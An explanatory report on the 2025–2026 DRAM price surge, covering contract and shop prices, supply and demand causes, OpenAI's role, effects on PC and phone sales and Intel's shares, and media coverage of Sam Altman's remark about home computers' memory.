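The first two rises are TrendForce's findings after each quarter ended, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* and DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). The other three are forecasts from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* and Evertiq. Such forecasts can be far off. On 5 January 2026, DRAMeXchange's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price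 Increases in 1Q26* (2026) predicted a first-quarter rise of 55–60%. Four weeks later, TrendForce (2026) raised that to 90–95%, which was still slightly too low.

Revenue figures offer a check on the forecasts. Counterpoint's figures, as TechRadar reported them, put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 369% above a year earlier, although makers shipped only about 4% more memory. The average price per gigabyte therefore rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.04). That average includes HBM, which GamesBeat reports was cheaper in the second quarter than a year before. Ordinary DRAM must have risen by more than the average, so the table's 5.0 to 5.7 times looks about right. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a brief on a Chinese finance site, gives steeper rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. Those would put ordinary DRAM at seven times its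 price of a year earlier or more, which is hard to reconcile with the revenue figures.

An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had an average contract price of $27.50 in October 2026, up from $26 in September, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026). When DRAMeXchange began tracking that chip in June 2016, it cost $2.90. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost about $52 in October 2026, its tenth monthly record in a row, according to 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). That is about $3.25 per gigabit, well above the $2 or so that Counterpoint estimated for DRAM in general. Price ceilings in the biggest customers' long-term agreements may explain the gap.

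The same article says DDR5 prices had more than doubled since the end of 2025. TechRadar reported that the price of a common DDR5 chip had risen more than fivefold since October 2025. Both can be true because prices rose so fast in the last weeks of 2025 that measuring from December instead of October leaves out much of the increase.

Spot prices had begun to slip by November 2026. Suppliers were cutting prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further falls, according to *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026). On 27 November, the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip sold for $60.33 on the spot market and the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for $42.71, both down by less than 1% from the previous reading (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). But the contract price of ordinary PC memory rose in November for the eighth month in a row, though more slowly because PC sales were weak, according to *낸드값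 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (이데일리, 2026).

Shop prices jumped earlier and then moved less. Corsair's Vengeance 32-gigabyte DDR5-6000 kit, popular for gaming PCs, rose from a low of just over $100 to $339 in November 2025 and $439 in early January 2026, according to 3DTested. Overclock3D's *DDR5 nightmare* recorded a comparable Crucial kit in Britain at £79 in September 2025 and £314 around the end of the year, when buyers had to wait until February or later for delivery. Tom's Hardware reproduced a chart, posted by PC enthusiasts, showing that the average price of a 32-gigabyte kit in the European Union rose from about €100 in early autumn 2025 to between €430 and €470 in early February 2026.

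Prices then fell a little. By May, HotHardware's *DDR5 Memory Prices Are Finally Moving In The Right Direction* listed a slightly faster Corsair kit at $379.99. In about June, Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum* found no 32-gigabyte kit available for less than $374.97.

### Why a small shortfall moves prices so much

Memory shipments grew by 4% over the year while the price more than quadrupled. This could happen if demand grew much faster than shipments and buyers were slow to cut their purchases as the price rose.

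Economists describe that reluctance with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the elasticity for DRAM is a constant 0.2, so that a 1% higher price puts off only 0.2% of purchases. If 10% of the supply disappears, the price has to climb until buyers want only 90% of what they wanted before:

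price multiple = 0.9^(−1/0.2) = 0.9^(−5) ≈ 1.69

A 10% shortfall raises the price by 69%, but this result depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the increase is only 23%, and at 0.1 the price nearly triples.

The real number was probably low, at least at first. No computer works without DRAM, and nothing else can take its place. A cloud company that has already paid for processors and a building would lose far more by leaving them idle than by overpaying for memory.

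The formula also works in reverse. With an elasticity of 0.2, a price 4.5 times as high means buyers would have wanted about 35% more memory at the old price than makers could supply. Since supply grew by 4%, demand at the old price would have grown by about 41% in a year, which is fast but believable for an industry in the middle of an enormous building program.

Buyers become more sensitive to price as memory takes up more of their budget. According to Evertiq, PC and phone makers are now close to the limit of the memory costs they can absorb. TrendForce gives this as one of two reasons for the slower price rises at the end of 2026, along with the price ceilings in long-term agreements.

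### Where the demand came from

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the major cloud companies' investment would grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It also forecast that DRAM and flash storage together would make up 47% of that investment in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

These figures measure spending, so the price rise inflates them, and they are a better guide to what the shortage costs cloud companies than to how many more chips those companies need. If cloud investment was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026, with 93 for memory and 105 for everything else. In 2027 it would be 297, with 202 for memory and 95 for everything else. TrendForce was therefore forecasting that cloud companies would spend 50% more in 2027 than in 2026 but have less left for processors, buildings and power equipment.

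The companies' orders are better evidence of physical demand. As AI work moved from training models to running them, cloud companies shifted their buying from specialized AI servers toward general-purpose ones, according to DRAMeXchange. They then wanted RDIMMs in many sizes, on top of the HBM and the largest modules they were already buying. AI agents increased that demand further in 2026. Evertiq attributes the third-quarter rise in contract prices mainly to extra RDIMM orders from the North American cloud companies.

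Demand from PCs and phones was weak throughout, which would normally have lowered prices. But the cloud companies were willing to pay more to secure their supply, and DRAMeXchange reports that other customers accepted the same increases to keep their allocations.

### What held supply back

Moving wafers to HBM removes about three times as much ordinary memory as it adds in HBM, and TrendForce reported that makers were still shifting capacity toward HBM and servers in the spring of 2026. This must have contributed to the shortage, but HBM's role is easy to overstate. HBM contract prices fell in 2026, and SK Hynix's prices grew more slowly than its rivals' in the first half of the year because it sells the most HBM relative to its size. If HBM had been the main product in short supply, its price should have risen too. The rise may only have been delayed, since HBM contracts often fix prices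 well ahead, and Counterpoint expects a sharp increase in 2027. By 2026 the scarcest product seems to have been ordinary memory for ordinary servers.

Makers had also cut production of DDR4 and other older types of memory. This mattered more for the price rise than the big three's output cuts during the 2023 glut, which they had two years to reverse before prices took off. At late-November spot prices, DDR4 cost $5.34 per gigabit, 42% more than the faster, newer DDR5 at $3.77. AI servers have little use for DDR4, so AI demand can't directly explain the difference. The more likely reason is that makers stopped producing DDR4 faster than its users could switch. TrendForce expected memory for consumer electronics to have the steepest price rises of the third quarter because suppliers had "significantly curtailed" it.

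财联社 reports a forecast that the Korean makers will also produce at least 20% less PC memory in 2027 than in 2026. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect a larger drop, of 30% to 50%, in supply from the leading makers for two or three quarters. This range probably describes the supply left for customers without a long-term agreement. It can hardly refer to the makers' total output, since TrendForce expects their shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

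Han also writes that manufacturers "continue to restrict shipments". The makers do choose who gets the memory, but there is less reason to think that they are acting like a cartel and holding back finished chips, as many PC owners will take the phrase to mean. TrendForce put the makers' stocks at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, and holding back chips would have made those stocks grow.

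The big three memory makers could have invested more, and earlier. But new factories take so long to build that they would have had to commit when DRAM was cheap and few people expected this much demand. TrendForce expects them to increase wafer starts only modestly through 2027, partly by using cleanrooms that they buy or take over from other product lines.

Memory makers' caution about adding capacity has been very profitable. Samsung's DRAM revenue nearly doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, from $37.3 billion to $72.8 billion. TechInsights expects the three big makers to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM. That total must cover more than one year, since it exceeds TrendForce's forecast for the entire industry's DRAM revenue in 2027. Profits on this scale give the makers a strong incentive to build, but also make it comfortable to wait as long as no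 competitor builds first.

### Early and double orders

Worried customers made the shortage worse. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that TrendForce found PC makers still buying memory actively in the fourth quarter of 2026, despite poor laptop sales, because they expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. Buying early is sensible for each company, but together they add next year's demand to this year's shortage, and the higher price seems to confirm that they were right.

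Double ordering goes further. A company that needs 100,000 modules and expects to receive half of what it asks for may order 200,000, perhaps from two suppliers. The makers then see twice the real demand. If supply improves, the customer cancels the extra half, and any factory built to serve it stands idle. The makers know this from earlier booms, which is one reason they now ask for binding agreements before they expand.

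It is unclear how many orders were inflated, because an inflated order looks the same as a real one until somebody cancels it. I-Connect007 attributes the jump at the end of 2025 to "aggressive additional orders", which could have been real or inflated. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that some Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 server DRAM orders at the start of the fourth quarter of 2026, but North American companies quickly took the supply they gave up. This suggests that most of the demand was real.

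PC makers had little chance to hoard memory. StorageNewsletter reports that DRAM suppliers tightened deliveries to both PC makers and module makers in early 2026, so some PC makers had to buy finished modules at a higher price.

### How much of the rise is due to OpenAI

The price rise began at least three months before OpenAI signed its agreements. Contract prices for most kinds of DRAM had turned upward by the second quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share*, as PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies bought more and DRAM makers' inventories fell.

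The acceleration fits the accusation much better. In the European chart, shop prices were flat into early autumn and climbed sharply in October, the month of the announcement. Contract prices rose by nearly 50% that quarter and almost doubled in the next.

The letters were not binding and came too late to take memory off the market that quarter, but they could have raised prices by frightening buyers. A purchasing manager who read that one customer wanted 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early. Panic buying is the most convincing part of the case that Tom, of Moore's Law Is Dead, made against OpenAI. But cloud companies were placing additional server orders in the same quarter, which would have raised prices even without the Seoul announcement, so the price data alone can't separate the two effects.

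Panic buying is also a poor explanation for a year of rising prices. Companies that buy early out of fear eventually fill their storerooms and stop buying. That slowdown should have appeared within a few quarters, but in the second quarter of 2026 memory makers' inventories were still at historic lows and prices were still rising.

In spring 2026, shop prices for memory fell while contract prices held steady. TrendForce found that DDR5 kits were getting much cheaper in American, European and Chinese shops, but it forecast that contract prices would rise about another 60% that quarter. PC Gamer covered a report that spending cuts at OpenAI had "hit" memory prices, and HotHardware attributed the lower prices partly to a general realization that OpenAI would not buy 40% of the world's DRAM after all. This is a rough test, but if OpenAI's plans had been keeping prices high across the entire market,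 contract prices should have weakened too.

Even the dip in shop prices had other possible causes. PC Gamer's *Yes, some DDR5 RAM prices have dropped recently* pointed to Google's TurboQuant, a compression method meant to cut the memory AI models use to about a sixth. Its announcement coincided with a fall in memory makers' shares. The events of the spring therefore support a modest version of the claim, that news about OpenAI can move prices in the part of the market where traders and shops set them from day to day, which accounts for a minority of memory sales.

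Most market analysts attribute the price rise to broader demand rather than to OpenAI alone. DRAMeXchange blamed American cloud companies as a group for locking in capacity and forcing other buyers to pay more. TechInsights stressed that AI servers now need more ordinary memory, and Counterpoint pointed to data-center demand in general. OpenAI may still be partly responsible, since the cloud companies' orders include servers they rent to it, and OpenAI hasn't said how much DRAM it uses in total.

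Even with that number, dividing up the blame would be difficult. Suppose that OpenAI accounts for a tenth of the world's demand for DRAM, an invented share, and that the elasticity is 0.2 as before. Without OpenAI, the price would be 0.9^5, or about 59%, of what it is, so a rise to 4.5 times the old price would have been a rise to about 2.7 times. A critic could fairly say that memory would be about 41% cheaper without OpenAI, and a defender could fairly reply that the price would still have nearly tripled. But the same calculation applies to every other buyer of that size, and there could be ten of them, which can't each be responsible for 41% of the price.

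On this evidence, OpenAI's announcement probably made the price jump of late 2025 steeper, though nobody can say by how much. The high prices of late 2026 had much broader causes, and OpenAI was one large source of demand among several.

### When the shortage might end

Forecasters mostly agree that price rises will slow in 2027. At an event in Seoul on 18 November 2026, TrendForce predicted increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027.

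Two days later, 이데일리's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) carried a forecast that barely differs from TrendForce's, though it looks far more bullish. It forecast that the shortage would deepen and that Samsung's and SK Hynix's average DRAM price would be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. Prices were much lower in early 2026 than at the end of the year, which pulls down the 2026 average. The midpoints of TrendForce's ranges therefore put the average 2027 price about 45% above the 2026 average, even though the price rises by less than 20% between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2027.

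Memory would still be expensive if prices stabilized. If TrendForce is right, ordinary DRAM will cost between six and nearly nine times as much at the end of 2027 as in the third quarter of 2025.

The makers expect a long shortage. Samsung told investors in October that it would last until 2028. 권 reports that SK Hynix already has long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and Micron's New York factory won't add supply before 2030. Based on construction schedules, 2028 is a reasonable guess for when the shortage will first ease substantially. But the makers' predictions deserve some suspicion, because customers who expect years of scarcity will sign long contracts at high prices.

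Spot prices for flash storage, the other main kind of memory chip, fell by about 20%, and then the contract price of a common type dropped by 8% in November 2026, the first fall in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). DRAM could do the same, but it is further from that point, since DDR5's spot price in late November was still about 16% above its October contract price. As long as that gap remains, a buyer who refuses a contract would have to pay more on the spot market.

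Memory prices depend heavily on whether AI companies can keep paying. Elon Musk warned on 21 November that delays in starting data centers could leave the industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. A few days earlier, the Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan had played down the financial troubles of the smaller, AI-only cloud companies, saying they make up only about 8% of the market. But if demand is as insensitive to price as the illustration assumes, losing even 8% of it would lower prices by about a third.

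Some forecasters expect memory prices to fall in 2028. 이 (2026), in *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'*, describes how the Korean makers are using long-term contracts to protect their earnings if that happens. Samsung takes advance payments, which make it expensive for customers to leave. SK Hynix's contract prices reflect the market, so its customers have less reason to leave when prices drop, but its revenue would drop too.

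## During 2026: what the shortage did to home computers

The market-research firm IDC forecasts that PC makers will ship about 255 million computers in 2026, 13.9% fewer than in 2025. 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, which would be the lowest total since 2005. Average prices are rising steeply in both years.

The sales figures suggest that most people who want a computer can still get one, but they pay considerably more for it or accept less memory, and the cheapest models are disappearing. The day after the podcast came out, White (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible to have everybody have a…”*, made a stronger claim than these figures support, writing that "many consumers can no longer afford PCs, consoles, or phones" because of AI data centers.

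### Micron's withdrawal from the shops

On 3 December 2025, Micron (2025) announced that it was ending its 29-year-old consumer business, Crucial, which sold memory modules and storage drives that PC owners could install themselves. Micron would continue shipping Crucial products to shops, online retailers and distributors worldwide until the end of February 2026.

Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, blamed the surge in demand from AI data centers. Evertiq (2025) quotes him as saying Micron was leaving "to improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments".

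Micron gave up the Crucial brand and its retail sales, which is narrower than the departure from "consumer memory production" that White describes. The announcement didn't say that Micron would stop supplying chips to PC manufacturers. Micron also promised to honor Crucial warranties and keep selling Micron-branded products to business customers, according to StorageNewsletter's *Micron Announces Exit from Crucial Consumer Business* (2025). The factories kept running, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron is killing Crucial SSDs and memory in AI pivot* says the output that had gone to Crucial would go into HBM, server modules and drives for data centers.

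Micron had no part in the letters OpenAI signed in Seoul, though the two events were easy to connect because Micron's decision came two months later. OpenAI contributed to that decision only as one of the companies behind the general demand that Sadana described.

The withdrawal didn't cause an obvious jump in shop prices either. Corsair's 32-gigabyte kits were cheaper in May 2026 than in early January, when Crucial was still shipping. Leftover Crucial stock may have limited the effect. Home users still lost one of the few brands owned by a company that makes its own chips.

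### Fewer computers at higher prices

The table combines the December forecast with quarterly figures from IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) and the 2026 average price from 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年PC涨价27.8%，2027年再涨15.7%，4GB机型或回归* (2026). The two "implied" entries are estimates worked out from the other rows.

| Period | PCs shipped | Change on a year earlier | Average price, change on a year earlier |
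|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | | about +5% (implied) | |
| Q2 2026 | 69 million | −3.8% | |
| Q3 2026 | 62.7 million | −20.1% | |
| January–September 2026 | | −7% | about +20% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | | about −33% (implied) | +34.8% |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | 255 million | −13.9% | +27.8% |
| All of 2027 (forecast) | 227 million | −11.2% | +15.7% |

PC shipments had their worst third-quarter fall in IDC's records in 2026, according to a PCMag report relayed in Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026). Lenovo, Dell and HP, the three biggest makers, each shipped over 20% fewer PCs. EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) puts the quarter's total at 57 million, which differs from IDC's count. That figure probably comes from the research firm Omdia, since 新浪科技's *IDC&Omdia：2026年Q3全球PC出货量同比下降20.1%至21.2%* (2026) reports almost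 the same percentage for Omdia. The two firms evidently don't count exactly the same machines, but they report drops of about the same size.

Shipments count what manufacturers send to shops and distributors, which can differ from what people buy. In early 2026, makers and sellers stocked up ahead of expected price rises. That raised shipments in the first quarter and left sellers with full storerooms in the third, so the 20.1% fall exaggerates how quickly purchases declined. The 7% fall over nine months is a fairer measure.

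Even so, the decline may get steeper. Shipments were down 7% after nine months, so a 13.9% fall for the full year would require the last quarter to be about a third below the same quarter of 2025. IDC has become more pessimistic since October, when EconoTimes reported its 2026 forecast as a decline of 11.3%. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC doesn't expect the memory crisis to ease until late 2028, and TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) describes the recovery forecast for 2028 as slight.

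The price figures are less consistent. A rise of about 20% over nine months and 34.8% in the last quarter works out at around 23% for the year, not 27.8%. With either figure, buyers as a group will spend between 6% and 10% more on PCs in 2026 than in 2025 and receive 14% fewer of them.

The average price also rises when shops sell fewer cheap models, even if no model's price changes. Suppose a shop sells 50 laptops at $500 and 50 at $1,000, for an average of $750. If it can then get only 25 of the cheaper ones, the average rises 11% to $833. Some of IDC's increase must come from this effect, because Hunt reports that memory costs are pushing affordable machines off the market. Buyers who can't spend more are still worse off, because they have fewer machines to choose from.

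IDC research director Jitesh Ubrani thought sellers with too much stock might offer promotions, but he expected prices to stay far above those of a year earlier.

### What 16 gigabytes cost a PC maker

A hypothetical laptop with 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) of DRAM, sold at the average PC price, can illustrate how much of the higher price could come from memory.

中财网's *AI需求挤占内存资源 2027手机PC市场销量价格双杀* (2026) reports that IDC forecasts that average at $1,331 for 2027. The article misdates IDC's 2026 shipment decline to 2027, so its figures need some caution, but this one produces believable results. Working backward through IDC's annual increases gives about $900 for 2025, and adding the 34.8% increase forecast for the last quarter of 2026 gives about $1,210. For memory, the example uses the upper end of the price range before the shortage and Counterpoint's estimate for late October 2026.

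| | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, per gigabit | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| 16 gigabytes of DRAM | $38 | $256 |
| Price of the laptop | $900 | $1,210 |
| Memory as a share of the price | 4% | 21% |

The memory costs $218 more and the laptop $310 more, so memory accounts for about 70% of the laptop's price increase. The flash chips in storage drives also became much more expensive and could explain a good part of the rest.

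The result depends on what the maker pays for memory. A company without a long-term agreement might have paid October's contract price for DDR5, about $3.25 per gigabit, which would make its 16 gigabytes cost $416, or 34% of the laptop's price. A maker that bought its "autumn 2025" memory in October, when prices were already rising, may have paid around $80 instead of $38. On those two figures, the memory's extra cost exceeds the whole increase in the laptop's price, so the maker has to accept a lower profit or put less memory in the machine.

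### Less memory in each machine

Manufacturers have started to do the latter. 新浪科技 reports that laptop memory is returning to 8 gigabytes, after 16 had become standard over the previous two years. It credits Apple's MacBook Neo with reviving interest in 8-gigabyte laptops and also mentions Dell's XPS 13 and HP. The site expects many entry-level laptops could have only 4 gigabytes in 2027, which would be a severe test for Windows 11.

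At $2 per gigabit, a maker saves $128 by cutting a computer's memory from 16 gigabytes to 8, and another $64 by cutting it from 8 to 4. The saving is big enough to keep a cheap laptop on sale, but price statistics understate what buyers have lost, because a laptop that still costs $700 and has half the memory doesn't show up as a price rise.

Having less memory also limits what people can do with AI at home. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can't hold the 15-gigabyte model described earlier, even with every other program closed. Many new PCs are therefore becoming less useful for running AI models locally, just as more people are getting interested in doing so.

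Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), an interview with SemiAnalysis chief executive Dylan Patel, comes with a summary that describes high prices as forcing consumers out of the market and freeing DRAM for AI. That is how a shortage normally works, but the missing PCs free surprisingly little. IDC's forecast for 2026 is about 41 million PCs below the 2025 total. At 16 gigabytes each, they would have needed some 5.2 billion gigabits:

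5.2 billion gigabits ÷ 21,000 gigabits per wafer ≈ 250,000 wafers a year

This is about 21,000 wafers a month, or roughly 1% of the world's DRAM capacity. If makers also cut all of the other 255 million PCs from 16 gigabytes to 8, they would free about another 3%. These cuts hurt households much more than they help data centers. (The 21,000-gigabit figure comes from an older, less dense chip and ignores faulty dies, but these two errors at least partly offset each other.)

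### Phones and consoles

Phones are following almost the same course as PCs. According to 凤凰网, IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and by another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million. It expects the average price of a phone to rise by 28.7% in 2026, to $586, and to reach $682 in 2027. Cheap phones are affected most, since a maker has little room to absorb higher memory prices in a $150 phone. 中财网 reports that Android phones under $200 are falling from 42% of the market in 2025 to 28%.

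Sony and Microsoft raised the prices of their game consoles, and 中财网 says that their sales fell as a result.

### What else hurt PC sales

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older PCs can't run Windows 11. Some owners therefore replaced their computers in 2025, which made that year's shipments unusually high and left those owners with no reason to buy again in 2026. Part of the fall in shipments would probably have happened even if memory had stayed cheap. A weaker economy also hurts sales, and IDC warned in October that conditions had worsened since the previous quarter.

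But neither of these can explain the higher prices, because sellers usually have to cut prices when customers lose interest. When sales fall while prices rise by a fifth or more, the problem is costs or supply.

Tariffs are a poor explanation for an increase in the worldwide average price, because a tariff applies only in the country that imposes it, though American buyers may well have paid more as a result. IDC's summary of the third quarter cites supply problems, high prices driven by data-center construction, and early stocking in reaction to memory prices. It mentions neither tariffs nor Windows 10.

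Phones are the best comparison because no Windows support deadline brought forward purchases of them. Yet IDC's 2026 forecasts for phones and PCs are within about a percentage point of each other in both shipments and prices. The two markets differ in many ways, but both depend heavily on memory. This suggests that memory caused most of the increase in PC prices and probably most of the fall in shipments, while the aftermath of the Windows 10 support deadline and the weak economy added an unknown amount.

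### Intel's fall on 30 October

Some coverage of Altman's remark also mentioned a sharp fall in shares of Intel, which makes processors for PCs and servers. The shares fell nearly 30% in early trading on 30 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall sharply with poor tech results* (2026). They closed almost 29% lower, at $65.76, on what TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) calls the company's worst day since 1974.

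Intel had published its third-quarter results the evening before, and they were better than the reaction suggests. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that revenue from data centers and AI rose by 78%, to $7.3 billion, while revenue from the group that includes PC processors fell by 5%, to $8.1 billion. The AI boom had so far brought Intel far more business (about $3.2 billion) than the PC slump had taken away (about $0.4 billion).

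Investors were reacting to Intel's forecast. The company expected fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the $17.1 billion analysts expected, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said memory was one of the main problems in the PC market and would remain a very serious one in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔Q4展望不及预期股价暴跌23%，营收预期低于分析师逾10亿美元* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg story. Intel predicted that the PC market would shrink by about 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, close to IDC's numbers.

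The weak PC market was therefore a major cause, though not the only one. An explosion at an Intel factory in Israel had killed two workers and stopped production, and Intel estimated the lost revenue at about $600 million over two quarters. If half of that loss falls in the fourth quarter, it explains about a fifth of the gap between Intel's forecast and the analysts'. Tan also said material shortages had held back the data-center business, which had more orders than it could fill.

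Investors were also worrying about the cost of AI in general, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had dropped more than 12% the day before. Intel had further to fall than most, because its shares had nearly quadrupled between January and late June. But other companies' share prices suggest that the PC slump contributed a good deal to Intel's fall. Before trading opened on 30 October, Dell was down 13% and AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, was down 10%, while Nvidia had lost only 3%, according to *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026).

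Altman's remark did not affect Intel's results, which came out on the same day as the podcast but covered a quarter that had ended on 26 September. PC makers had already been struggling with memory prices for about a year.

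## 29 October to 3 November 2026: the remark and how the first reports linked it to prices

Altman's remark about home computers took up a few sentences of a conversation that lasted more than 49 minutes. He was talking over beers with John Collison, who hosts the podcast Cheeky Pint and co-founded the payments company Stripe. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) divides the episode into chapters, and the remark comes about four minutes into the one on computing power. The page's summary covers subjects from flaws in PHP software to robotics but doesn't mention memory, so the podcast's makers apparently didn't expect this to be the part people would argue about.

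Altman began by saying that people who want local inference assume open-source models running on their own machines will make data centers unnecessary. He called it "quite terrible" "from a global allocation perspective" for everybody to have some of the world's limited DRAM "sitting in their own computer and being used 5% of the time". In such a shortage, he said, "you want maximum utilization in the cloud", but many people somehow have the opposite intuition. McKay (2026) quotes the whole passage in *Sam Altman*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo.

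The argument has four steps:

1. The world has a limited supply of DRAM.
2. Home computers use theirs only 5% of the time.
3. A data center can keep the same amount of memory busy for much longer, because many people share it.
4. During a shortage, DRAM therefore does more good in data centers than in homes.

Altman didn't spell out the third step, but his contrast between homes and the cloud depends on it.

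This argument is a good one when applied to memory that somebody buys specifically to run AI at home. Suppose a home model takes up 15 gigabytes and a much better model in a data center takes up 1,000. If the data center's copy can serve 50 people at once, and each customer is active 5% of the time at hours spread evenly over the day, one copy is enough for about 1,000 customers. That is 1 gigabyte each, plus some room for their conversations. Even if all of it is HBM, which takes about three times as much wafer per gigabyte, the data center needs only about a fifth as much wafer per person. These numbers are invented, but they could change a good deal before home computers needed less wafer per person.

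The argument is much weaker against running AI on computers people already own, which Altman was also discussing. Someone who starts running a model on a 32-gigabyte gaming PC needs no new DRAM and uses the existing chips more, which is an improvement by Altman's own standard.

It is also unclear how much Altman meant to condemn. He may have meant only that running AI is a poor reason to put more memory into homes, and his sentences about local inference suggest this. But "everybody" and "their own computer" are broad terms, and someone who heard only the sentence containing them could reasonably conclude that he thinks home computers have too much memory in general. Altman later said he wanted people to have plenty of RAM, but he said so after a backlash, so it is weak evidence of what he originally meant. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals* treated the later statement as a retreat.

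### How the quotation spread

Much of the early coverage repeated the same few sentences, which sites took from one another. Tom's Hardware published its article on 30 October, the day after the episode came out. Sozinov credited both the podcast and Tom's Hardware the same day in *Quite terrible*, on the laptop-review site Notebookcheck. Holwerda (2026) also took the passage from Tom's Hardware for *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM*, a short post on OSnews. TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* took it from the games site IGN. GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5%* included a Reddit post about the remark.

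The quotation is not in doubt, because the video is public and the published versions differ only slightly. For example, GamesRadar+ kept a couple of Altman's "like"s, while most other outlets removed them.

Reports varied widely in how much of the remark they quoted. Holwerda's post starts at "From a global allocation perspective", so it leaves out local inference. GamesRadar+ offered its quotation "for full context" but started it at the same place. Its writer, Duncan Robertson, took Altman to want more memory for training AI models, but the passage is about running them.

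White, whose article for the games site FRVR also appeared on 30 October, quoted nearly all of the passage. Altman said that people think they won't need "all the stuff" in the data center, and White inserted "[DRAM]" after "stuff". Altman more probably meant everything a data center contains, including processors.

White also reported more of the surrounding conversation than most. Altman talked about Jalapeno, a processor OpenAI is designing for its own use, and said the world would have limited silicon capacity. He suggested AI might find large efficiency gains or even invent something as important as the transistor. So he was talking about a general scarcity of chips, with home memory as one example.

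EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) makes the remark sound milder than it was. The article quotes only the sentence about the cloud, omits "quite terrible", and describes Altman as urging cloud operators to use their memory more intensively. Altman did want cloud memory to be in heavy use, but he was arguing with people who want to run AI at home. The article gives little indication of why the remark angered people.

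### Headlines that went further than the quotation

By 31 October the story had spread beyond PC hardware sites. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI’s CEO Thinks Your Laptop’s Memory Should Be in a Data Center*, presented the remark as news for Micron investors. Moon covered it for Engadget, and at about the same time de Boer covered it for Gadget Review in *Sam Altman Wants Your Laptop’s RAM*. TechRadar published *Is Sam Altman going to break into my house* on 2 November.

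The table compares the headlines with the passage that McKay quotes.

| Date | Source | What the headline has Altman saying or doing | Compared with his words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Tom's Hardware | "says" it's "quite terrible" for your PC to have RAM | Close, but without the shortage |
| 30 October | White | "says" it's terrible for everybody to have DRAM "instead of shoving it all in datacentres" | A long quotation, but "all" is White's addition |
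| 30 October | Sozinov | "says" PCs waste the limited supply | A fair paraphrase |
| 30 October | EconoTimes | "calls for" fuller use of cloud memory | Milder |
| 30 October | McKay | claims that all the RAM "should belong to me" | Satire in the form of a quotation |
| 31 October | TechRadar | "says" it's "quite terrible" that you're using RAM | Nearly the reverse, since he complained that people hardly use it |
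| 31 October | Moon | "is upset at you for hoarding RAM" | Adds anger and an accusation |
| 31 October | Ehsan | "thinks" your laptop's memory should be in a data center | Applies a point about supply to chips already in a laptop |
| About 1 November | de Boer | "says" personal computers are hoarding | Attributes to him a word he didn't use |
| 2 November | TechRadar | might "steal my RAM" (the headline adds that he won't) | A joke |
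| 2 November | GamesRadar+ | "thinks" gaming PCs use RAM 5% of the time | Narrows "everybody" to gamers |
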